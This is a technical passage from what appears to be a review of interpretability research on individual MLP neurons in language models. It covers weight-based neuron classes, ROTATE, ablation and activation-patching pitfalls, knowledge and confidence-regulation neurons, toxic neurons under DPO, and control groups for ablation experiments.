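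$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

An ungated neuron has one such cosine, between its input and output vectors. A gated neuron has three, and two of them define the classes. Reversing the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ together, which leaves the model unchanged, doesn't affect $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$. It does reverse the sign of $\cos(w_{\text{gate}}, w_{\text{out}})$, so only the size of that cosine counts. With a threshold of 0.5, this gives six classes:

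| Class | $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ | Size of $\cos(w_{\text{gate}}, w_{\text{out}})$ | Effect when the gate value is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds more of the direction that opened the gate |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Strengthens the linear direction, whichever sign it has |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Removes some of the direction that opened the gate |
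| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Weakens the linear direction, whichever sign it has |
| Proportional change | In between | Above 0.5 | Adds or removes the gate direction in proportion to the linear value |
| Orthogonal output | In between | Below 0.5 | Writes a direction that it doesn't read |

Let $r$ be a vector of length 1 representing the prediction "review", and suppose all three of a neuron's vectors equal $r$. If the residual stream contains 2 units of $r$, the gate and linear values are both 2 and the activation is 3.5. The neuron adds $3.5r$, raising the total to 5.5 units, which is enrichment. If the output vector is $-r$ instead, the activation is still 3.5, but the neuron subtracts $3.5r$ and leaves −1.5 units, which is depletion. In a real model, the neuron reads a rescaled copy of the stream. The "review" neuron from the case studies belongs to the enrichment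 class, since its two input vectors have cosines of 0.71 and 0.50 with its output vector. The "again" neuron belongs to the depletion class, with cosines of −0.85 and 0.72.

When the gate value is negative, the effect reverses. If the stream contains −1 unit of $r$, both values are −1 and the activation is 0.27. The enrichment neuron then adds $0.27r$, which slightly weakens the direction already present. The depletion neuron slightly strengthens it. The class names therefore describe what a neuron does at positive gate values.

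In the conditional classes, the gate responds to something other than what the linear and output vectors represent. For example, the gate might respond to signs that a verb comes next, while the linear and output vectors both represent "review". Such a neuron strengthens the residual stream's existing evidence for or against "review", but only where a verb is likely.

### Double checking

The gate and linear vectors of a neuron can be perpendicular and still help to detect the same concept. Suppose the direction $(1,1)$ stands for a concept, $w_{\text{gate}}$ is $(1,0)$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ is $(0,1)$. The two reading vectors have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. The table compares such a neuron with one whose reading vectors are both $(1,0)$:

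| Residual stream | Activation with both vectors $(1,0)$ | Activation with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, 2)$ | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 3.5 | 0 |
| $(2, -2)$ | 3.5 | −3.5 |

Double checking makes the neuron more selective, because the gate and linear values must both be positive to produce a large positive activation. It also lets the neuron push the residual stream the opposite way when the gate is open but the linear value is negative. Neuron 8607 in layer 25 of OLMo-7B may work like this. It activates on "Paris", and all three of its vectors relate to cities, although the linear vector is not very similar to the other two. When the linear value is negative, the neuron would promote related words that aren't cities, such as words for national governments. "Paris" can also mean the French government. Gerstner and Schütze inferred this from the weights and did not test it.

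Gerstner and Schütze suggest that so many neurons have nearly perpendicular reading vectors because double checking is useful. But OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, so reading vectors would be nearly perpendicular even without training. A cosine near zero is therefore evidence of double checking only if the two vectors also have related token lists, which Gerstner and Schütze show for only a handful of neurons.

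### From case studies to a census

Because the classes depend only on weights, they cover every neuron in a model. These are the counts for OLMo-7B:

| Class | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

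The six case studies cover one neuron from each class, so they don't show how much the classes differ in size. The "review" and "again" neurons come from two classes that together contain 0.3% of the model's neurons. The "well" neuron comes from the largest class whose neurons write to a direction they read.

Gerstner and Schütze repeated the count for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, which they present as representative, a quarter of all neurons write to a direction they read, and up to half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The overall share varies between models and is 45% in OLMo-7B.

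The trend with depth is more consistent. In all 12 models, the median of $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, while depletion and proportional change become more common in the last few. The details vary by model. In Yi 6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The next several layers have almost none, and their share rises again around layers 11 to 17. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion peaks in layer 9 of 16, at 17% of the layer's neurons.

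Gerstner and Schütze's explanation is that early-middle layers add related information, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland, and that the last layers remove information that isn't useful for predicting the next token. This fits earlier work on how models recall facts, but they had not yet tested the explanation by ablating neurons.

A cosine needs a baseline, and Oh and colleagues provide a good one for models without gates. They shuffled the pairing of input and output vectors within each layer 999 times. Their score measures how closely a layer's reading and writing directions correspond, regardless of sign. In every trained model, the real pairing scored higher than all the shuffled ones, whereas before training it scored about the same. So training links what a neuron reads to what it writes. But the sign of the link differs from that in gated models, since 83.2% of neurons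 in the 405-million-parameter models write against the direction they read.

### The link to how often the gate is open

Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and a Pythia model, almost all the neurons that were active on a very large share of tokens had input and output vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network. The paper lists the pattern among its unexplained results.

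Gated neurons show a similar pattern. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation between $\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$ and how often a neuron's gate value is positive. They include code to compute it for layer 15 of OLMo-7B but don't report the coefficient. The sign convention can't have produced the correlation, because flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes neither quantity. The correlation is surprising because the gate value depends on $w_{\text{gate}}$, which doesn't appear in the cosine.

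The correlation affects how to interpret the census, because neurons in the two enrichment classes tend to have positive gate values less often. When the gate value is negative, they weakly do the opposite of what their class name suggests. "Conditional enrichment" may therefore describe a neuron's strong activations but not its behavior on most tokens, where the gate value is negative.

### Thresholds, meaning and effect

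Gerstner and Schütze describe their threshold of 0.5 as fairly permissive, and small changes to it would reclassify two of the neurons in their case studies. The "review" neuron counts as enrichment because its gate and output vectors have a cosine of 0.5048. The "these" neuron counts as conditional depletion because the same cosine has an absolute value of 0.4992, and a threshold of 0.49 would have made it a plain depletion neuron.

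The name "orthogonal output" is also loose. The "there" neuron belongs to this class although its gate and output vectors have a cosine of −0.41, about 26 times the typical size for random vectors. Gerstner and Schütze see no cluster of neurons around zero in their plots, and conclude that even this class changes the directions it reads to some extent. Comparing each neuron with mismatched pairs of vectors would avoid a fixed cutoff. According to Oh and colleagues, a later paper by Gerstner and colleagues does this and sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones.

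Similar vectors don't always have similar meanings, either. "Ireland" and "Dublin" may have similar vectors, but they are different things, while double checking involves nearly perpendicular vectors that relate to one concept. Polysemantic neurons are also a problem, because a single cosine averages over everything the neuron does. Suppose the first number in the stream stands for French and the second for legal text, and a neuron has $w_{\text{in}} = (1,1)$ and $w_{\text{out}} = (1,-1)$. When its gate is open, the neuron strengthens the French direction on French text and weakens the legal direction on legal text. But the cosine is 0, so the neuron could be classified as orthogonal output.

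A neuron's class also doesn't show how much the neuron matters to the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their weights feed into five induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Ablating the top 1,000 neurons, or 2.7% of the total, removed 19.5% of the model's gain from repetition, while ablating random sets from the same layers removed 0.1%. The ranking had clearly identified a relevant group, but only ablation showed that removing the top 100 neurons reduced the gain by less than 1%.

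### Splitting one neuron's weights with ROTATE

ROTATE, a method that Avrahamy and colleagues published in April 2026, addresses polysemantic weights by splitting a single weight vector into several directions, each with its own group of tokens. It treats high kurtosis as a sign that a vector stands for one concept. Neurons that earlier researchers had identified as promoting a single concept had a median kurtosis higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

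Starting from a weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a vector $v$ that minimises

$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The first term rewards a projection with a few extreme tokens. The rest penalises moving away from $w$, since otherwise the search could end at any high-kurtosis direction, even one unrelated to the neuron. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After finding a vector, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme values and searches again, so that the next search finds a different group of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues did this 50 times per weight vector and called the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

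To test whether the channels of the gate vector match the neuron's behaviour, they had a language model describe each one from its top 50 tokens and the texts that activated it most. A language model then wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 neutral ones. The channel passed if the neuron's average peak activation was higher on the fitting texts, with $p < 0.05$. They sampled 100 random neurons from each of four layers. For comparison, they took the SAE features most similar to each weight vector and described them either in the same way or with the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website. These are the shares that passed:

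| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAE features, same kind of description | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| SAE features, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did best in every layer, but more than half of its channels failed the test in Gemma. The test is also lenient. Descriptions unrelated to the neuron should pass about 5% of the time, but the random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time, perhaps because texts about almost any specific topic activate a neuron more than neutral texts do. ROTATE finds the channels from weights alone, but the descriptions also drew on activating texts, so the scores don't measure how well descriptions based only on the token lists would do. A simpler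 method, which takes the top tokens of the ordinary projection, masks them and takes the next ones, scored no better than chance on Gemma.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate vector. They assigned each of a neuron's top 1,000 examples to the channel that best matched the example's residual stream. Removing that channel brought the neuron's activation on the example close to zero, while removing a channel that other examples matched best left it almost unchanged. Some of this follows from arithmetic, because the gate value is a dot product and they removed the direction that the example matched most closely.

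For the output vector, they substituted the vector for a word in a prompt that asks the model to repeat words, then counted the tokens the model produced. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens appear 87% to 90% less often, while removing a different channel made them appear 14% to 24% more often. This shows that the channels hold separate information that the model can put into words. The experiment didn't measure whether removing a channel changes the model's predictions on ordinary text.

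## Changing a single neuron to test its effect

A neuron's weights and top examples can suggest what it does, but to find out what depends on it, researchers have to replace its activation and see how the output changes. Several replacement values are reasonable, and they can lead to different conclusions. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the conclusion can also depend on the output measure and on the texts that supply the values.

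### Zero, mean, resample and patching

| Method | New activation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Zero means that the neuron is off |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a set of texts | The average is a neutral value |
| Resample ablation | Its activation on another text, with the effects averaged over many texts | The other texts lack what the researcher wants to remove |
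| Activation patching | Its activation on one chosen text | The two texts differ only in the property under study |

Zero has no special meaning for most neurons. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, it carries little information about the text, but setting it to zero gives later layers an input they have never received. Mean and resample ablation usually keep the activation closer to its normal values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these methods remove only the information that varies across the reference texts. If all the reference texts are in English, the methods leave a neuron's usual response to English in place.

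*The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that inserting the average activation (mean ablation) is not the same as averaging the effects of many different activations (resample ablation). Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on French text and 0 on English text, and half of the reference texts are French. The average is 2, a value that never occurs. Suppose a later neuron switches on whenever this activation exceeds 3. On French text, zero ablation and mean ablation both switch the later neuron off, and resampling does so half the time. If the threshold is 1, mean ablation has no effect on French text, while the results of the other two methods stay the same. A researcher who used only mean ablation would then conclude that the first neuron doesn't matter. Gated neurons can cause a similar problem. If one is 5 on half of all tokens and −5 on the other half, its average is 0, a value it never has.

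With activation patching, a researcher can ask a more specific question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from one prompt, inserts one of those activations while the model processes the other prompt, and measures how much the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change. A neuron that only signals that the answer is a place has the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing.

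The direction of the patch also matters. Noising inserts an activation from the altered prompt into the original run, which tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer. Denoising inserts an activation from the original prompt into the altered run, which tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. If the answer requires two neurons, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either neuron is enough, noising only one has no effect, and denoising either one restores the answer.

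Restoring a neuron's activation can be enough to bring back the model's answer even when other components are also essential. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation brings back the answer because that activation already includes the result of the head's copying.

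### When ablation has no effect

An ablation can have little effect because other parts of the model compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that do little until a researcher disables the main ones. They cite a result in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a component normally adds 10 to a token's score, ablating it would lower the score by only 3. The remaining 30% is still easy to see for a large component, but may be too small to detect for a single neuron.

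Researchers can check for compensation by measuring two effects. They measure the total effect with all later layers free to respond to the change, and the direct effect with those layers held at their original values. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that later layers are compensating. This check can't detect a second neuron that already had the same effect, because that neuron's output is the same before and after the ablation. To detect such duplicates, researchers can ablate the suspected neurons together.

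### When an effect comes from an unnatural state

A large effect can also mislead, because patching a single neuron can produce a state that no text would, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around $(3, 3)$. One text gives $(4, 3)$ and another gives $(3, 4)$. Patching the first neuron's activation from the first text into the second gives $(4, 4)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each activation is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that patching enough pairs of texts will always lead outside the natural region, unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

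Changing a neuron can put the model in an unnatural state. This does no harm if later layers respond as they would to a natural state. But it may activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, and this pathway may happen to produce the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' answers stayed the same, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. They changed the residual stream rather than single neurons, and some of their interventions used a method that searches for the most effective direction to change. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of this method's successes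 relied mainly on the added pathways, for three of the four kinds of pathway. A search for the single neuron with the largest effect may carry a similar risk, though Liu and Chen didn't test that.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later neurons leaving their usual range. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the known cases in which every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual, as in the circle example.

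A common precaution is to measure how far an intervention moves the model from its natural states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions on Gemma 3 left the residual stream very similar to the original, with cosines above 0.99. The paper describes this as well within the natural range, but it also reports that 90% of natural cosines fall between 0.997 and 1. Closeness to natural states is weak evidence by itself. In Liu and Chen's he/she task, successes that relied on added pathways tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. The Gemma paper's better argument is that intervening at the next token disturbed the model by a similar amount but had a very different effect on its stated confidence.

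### The "an" neuron

A language model has to produce "a" or "an" before it produces the next word, even though the sound of that word determines which is correct. In 2023, the winners of an interpretability hackathon looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that determines which article it produces. Their work is still a clear example of patching one neuron, although the model is now mainly of historical interest.

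To make the model predict "an", they used a prompt that describes someone picking a pear from a pear tree and stops before saying what the person picks from an apple tree. The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made "a" more likely than "an". They then ran the lemon prompt and set each neuron in layer 31, one at a time, to its activation on the apple prompt. Restoring neuron 892 in this way recovered 50% of the original difference between the scores of "an" and "a". Restoring the whole layer recovered 49%, so the effects of the layer's other neurons roughly cancelled out.

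The neuron probably does this by raising the score of "an" rather than lowering the score of "a", because its output weights match the vector for "an" much better than those for other tokens. The researchers also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. Both findings are consistent with the patching result.

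Restoring the activation showed that this neuron can bring back about half of the preference for "an" on one pair of prompts. It didn't show that the model needs the neuron, and some other neurons also have output weights that favour "an". Testing whether the model needs it would require patching in the other direction or ablating the neuron. The result also didn't answer the original question of how GPT-2 determines when to use "an". As in the Nobel example, the restored activation already included the results of computation in earlier layers, which had presumably identified "apple" as the likely next word.

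The same approach gave a less clear result for a neuron whose output weights favour "though". Its activation didn't closely follow how often the model predicted "though", partly because the neuron also promotes "however". To find cleaner cases, the researchers searched for neuron-token pairs in which the neuron strongly favours the token and few other neurons do. The top five pairs all showed a strong correlation, but the search had selected them for being unusually exclusive.

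### Knowledge neurons

Research on "knowledge neurons" made a bolder claim, that a handful of neurons express each fact a model has learned. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, which predicts missing words in a text. They used 27,738 facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, and an average of about nine differently worded prompts per fact. For each prompt, they scored a neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its actual value $\bar a$ and adding up the resulting changes in the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

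$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar a)\,d\alpha = P(\bar a)-P(0)$$

Here $P'$ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's activation. The second equality follows from basic calculus, so the score is the drop in probability that zero-ablating this neuron alone would cause, apart from a small error because the researchers approximated the integral with 20 steps.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score. To remove neurons that respond to a particular wording, they then kept only those that appeared for most of a fact's prompts. They adjusted the required share of prompts until facts averaged two to five neurons each. The final average of 4.13 therefore largely reflects this procedure and doesn't show that BERT stores each fact in about four neurons.

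| Test | Knowledge neurons | Comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | Probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03% | Fell by 1.47% |
| Double the activations | Rose by 31.17% | Fell by 1.27% |
| Rewrite output weights to insert a new answer | New answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases | 0% |

In the first two tests, the comparison neurons were those with the highest activations. In the third, they were random.

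The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method selects neurons whose ablation lowers the probability of the correct answer. The doubling test and a test on web texts are more independent of this selection. In the web test, the neurons were more active when a text mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, for example, than when it mentioned only Ireland.

The third test is weak evidence about where BERT stores a fact. The researchers subtracted the vector for the old answer from each neuron's output weights and added eight times the vector for the new one. This can promote the new answer through any neuron that is active on the prompt, even one unrelated to the old answer. Random neurons may have failed only because they were inactive. A better comparison would have used low-scoring neurons that are active on the prompt.

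*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. It found one neuron in BERT linked to the singular words "this" and "that" and another linked to the plural words "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun but appears more often with a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

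These edits rarely changed which word the model preferred. In the most affected set of sentences, the share of correct choices fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on facts, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the desired answer only 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Dai and colleagues' results are consistent with these numbers. A relative drop of 29%, for example, lowers a probability of 0.90 to about 0.64, which leaves the answer as the model's first choice. Niu and colleagues accept that the neurons hold concentrated information, but argue that the rest of the model determines the final answer. Other parts of the model may also compensate for a changed neuron, so a low rate of changed answers is weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant.

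A successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored, either. Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits the weights of an MLP layer and almost always produces the desired answer. After they used it to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed a prompt beginning with "Rome" by calling the city the capital of Italy. Edits often failed to carry over when the statement was reversed, as here, or used a synonym. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that MLP layers store patterns of words rather than knowledge. The disagreement is partly about what "knowledge" means, but an edit that works for only one wording has not changed everything the model uses to recall the fact.

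### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons matter even though they favour hardly any token, such as the GPT-2 neuron whose output vector the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how such neurons affect predictions:

1. Before the model scores the possible next tokens, a final normalisation step rescales the residual stream. In GPT-2, it subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation.
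2. The unembedding almost ignores certain directions in the stream. In GPT-2 Small, this is true of about 12 of the 768 dimensions.
3. The neuron has large output weights that lie almost entirely in these directions, so its output makes the stream longer but barely affects any token's score directly.
4. The longer stream has a larger standard deviation, so the normalisation step divides everything by a larger number.
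5. The scores of all tokens move closer together but mostly keep their order, so the model becomes less confident without changing its top prediction.

Suppose a toy residual stream is $(3, 1, 0)$. The first two numbers are the scores of "good" and "bad", the only two tokens, and the unembedding ignores the third. For simplicity, suppose the normalisation step only divides by the root mean square, as it does in Llama models. The root mean square is 1.83, which gives scores of 1.64 and 0.55 and a probability of 75% for "good". If a neuron adds 6 to the third number, the root mean square rises to 3.92, the scores fall to 0.77 and 0.26, and the probability of "good" drops to 62%. Adding −6 would have the same effect, so a gated neuron could also lower confidence with a negative activation.

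To test whether real neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues set each of six such neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer to its mean and measured the average absolute change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens. They then repeated this while keeping the divisor in the normalisation step at its original value. If TE is the first change (the total effect) and DE is the second (the direct effect), the share that depends on the normalisation is

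$$1-\frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

For 100 random neurons, the two changes were about equal. For the six selected neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The neurons that lost the largest share of their effect also wrote most strongly into directions that have almost no effect on the unembedding's output. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons of this kind in six other models, the largest of which was Llama 2 7B.

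They also studied repeated text, where a model can become very sure of the next token. They took sequences of 100 tokens and repeated each one. During the repeat, they stopped each neuron's activation from rising above its average from the first pass. Doing this to neuron 2378 lowered the entropy of GPT-2 Small's predictions by up to 70%. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation nearly back to its level on the first pass, which is evidence that these heads drive the neuron during the repeat.

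The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but limits it when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently predicts the correct spelling of "mesotherapy", but the text misspells it, and the neuron reduces the resulting loss. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging. The ablations support the effect on confidence, but they don't establish whether the neuron developed for this purpose.

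The same paper describes neurons that affect confidence differently, by moving predictions towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the scores of common tokens. This brings the predictions closer to the actual frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

### Toxic neurons as a partial explanation

A neuron may have a real effect on a behaviour but explain only part of it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, re-examined how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. DPO is a fine-tuning method that trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. Earlier researchers had proposed that it works by dampening "toxic neurons", whose output weights point in the direction that a probe associates with toxic text.

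Those researchers had multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons in the fine-tuned model by ten and found that the model became toxic again. Yang and colleagues found that doubling the weights was enough to raise the model's toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.487. The score before fine-tuning was 0.453, so the intervention more than reversed DPO's reduction in toxicity. This shows that these neurons can make the model produce toxic text, but not that dampening them is the main way DPO prevents it.

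Zero ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero, can go wrong, as Yang and colleagues found when they then tried removing toxic neurons from the original model. Ablating the top 100 lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.403, but ablating the top 1,000 lowered it only to 0.436. Many toxic neurons have slightly negative average activations, which push the residual stream away from toxicity, and zero ablation removes this effect. When they instead ablated 1,000 toxic neurons with positive average activations, toxicity fell to 0.320. However, the model's general ability declined, with its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 21.7 to 30.0.

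To find the source of the reduction, they measured how much each neuron's output along the toxic direction changed after DPO. "Anti-toxic" neurons have output weights that point the opposite way, so they add to toxicity when their activation is negative. Four groups of neurons contributed to a gross reduction of 48.0 units. Other neurons changed in the opposite direction and cancelled most of it, leaving a net reduction of 7.2 units. Toxic neurons whose positive activations fell accounted for 31.8% of the gross reduction, or about 15.3 units, which is more than twice the net reduction.

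Yang and colleagues also set each group in the original model to its average activations after DPO and measured the toxicity of the text it wrote:

| Neurons changed | Toxicity | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, less positive after DPO | 0.335 | 48% |
| Anti-toxic, less negative | 0.410 | 18% |
| Toxic, more negative | 0.413 | 16% |
| Anti-toxic, more positive | 0.455 | −1% |
| First two groups | 0.239 | 87% |
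| All four groups | 0.114 | 138% |

By this measure, the dampened toxic neurons account for about half of DPO's effect rather than a third. The separate effects of the four groups add up to 81% of DPO's, but changing all four together gives 138%, so no single percentage can be a group's true share. The combined change has a larger effect than DPO, probably because it leaves out the neurons that DPO pushed towards toxicity.

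The figure also differs between versions of the work. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (2024), another workshop paper by the same team, attributes only 4.9% of the reduction to dampened toxic neurons. Both versions support the conclusion that the earlier explanation was incomplete, but the percentage depends on how the researchers calculate it.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

Like Joshi and colleagues, Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that measuring an effect does not identify the mechanism behind it. To conclude that a neuron or pathway normally produces the behaviour, researchers also need assumptions that rule out other explanations. Economists routinely state such assumptions when they make causal claims, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

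They name three assumptions behind activation patching. The first is that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, which was not true of the dampened toxic neurons. The second is that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway, the problem Liu and Chen studied. The third is that the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. The dispute over knowledge neurons is partly about this last assumption, since the probability of one word in a fill-in-the-blank prompt may be a poor measure of knowledge.

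Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers to see how often researchers state their assumptions. None had a section devoted to assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as the size of an ablation effect as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions the claim needs, and three others did so to some extent. In a second audit of 30 papers, neither of two coders found a section devoted to assumptions.

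The audits are weaker evidence than these counts suggest. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. In the audit of 30, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could not have found a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and say their argument doesn't depend on how common the problem is.

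They ask researchers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were wrong, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

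Lin and Liu recognise that such a section could become a formality. The fourth request is the most useful for work on single neurons because it calls for an additional experiment or a clear prediction. Stolfo and colleagues had no such section, but they tested their proposed pathway by holding the normalisation fixed, which supports their claim better than a list of untested assumptions would.

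## Control groups for experiments on sets of neurons

Researchers often ablate a whole set of neurons at once, since removing one may change too little to measure. They usually compare the result with that of ablating an equal number of random neurons. More damage to arithmetic from ablating the selected set doesn't show that its neurons are specific to arithmetic. Some neurons matter to almost everything a model does, and the selected set may include some of these, while a small random set is unlikely to include any.

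### Why random neurons are a weak control

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched for neurons that a model depends on whatever the task. They gave each model four prompts, which covered general knowledge, maths, programming and multilingual questions. They listed the neurons that were strongly active on all four, then set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero. Their definition of a neuron is broader than usual and includes rows and columns of the attention layers' weight matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they removed only 90 of about 1.2 million:

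| Test | Unchanged | 90 selected neurons removed | 90 random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.3% | 0% | 70.6% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 49.6% | 0% | 48.6% |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 79.2% | 0% | 77.0% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 53.2% | 0% | 54.5% |

The MMLU score of zero shows that the damage extended beyond maths. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of them right, and a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. A researcher who had tested only maths would have seen accuracy fall to zero with the selected neurons and by one point with the random ones, and might have concluded that the selected neurons were specific to maths.

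A set of neurons chosen for one task can easily include neurons that are used in every task. When Arora and colleagues traced the neurons behind several behaviours of the same Llama model, they found 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. They removed these by hand because a neuron that is always active provides little information about any particular task.

A matched control is a set of neurons that resembles the selected set in some respect that could explain the damage by itself. Researchers can match several things:

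| What the control shares with the selected neurons | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Their number | Removing any neurons does some damage |
| Their layers | Some layers are more fragile than others |
| The size of the change to their activations | Bigger changes do more damage |
| The total damage to the model | A weaker model does worse on every task |

The random control for the language neurons in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* matched the first three. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the random neurons had a tiny effect, which was no larger on the target language than on the others and roughly halved when the change was halved. The selected neurons had a large effect on their own language but damaged the other languages even less than the random ones did, so their large effect was specific to that language.

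A single control set doesn't show how much the result varies between sets. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, drew 1,000 control sets for an experiment on attention heads in GPT-2 Small and tested them all on data not used to choose the heads. Ablating the five selected heads did more damage than ablating the controls, with $p = 0.001$, about the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give. Huang also warns against measuring ablation effects near the bottom or top of a scale. For example, removing a model's arithmetic neurons will look harmless if the model already fails almost every arithmetic problem.

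### Double dissociations

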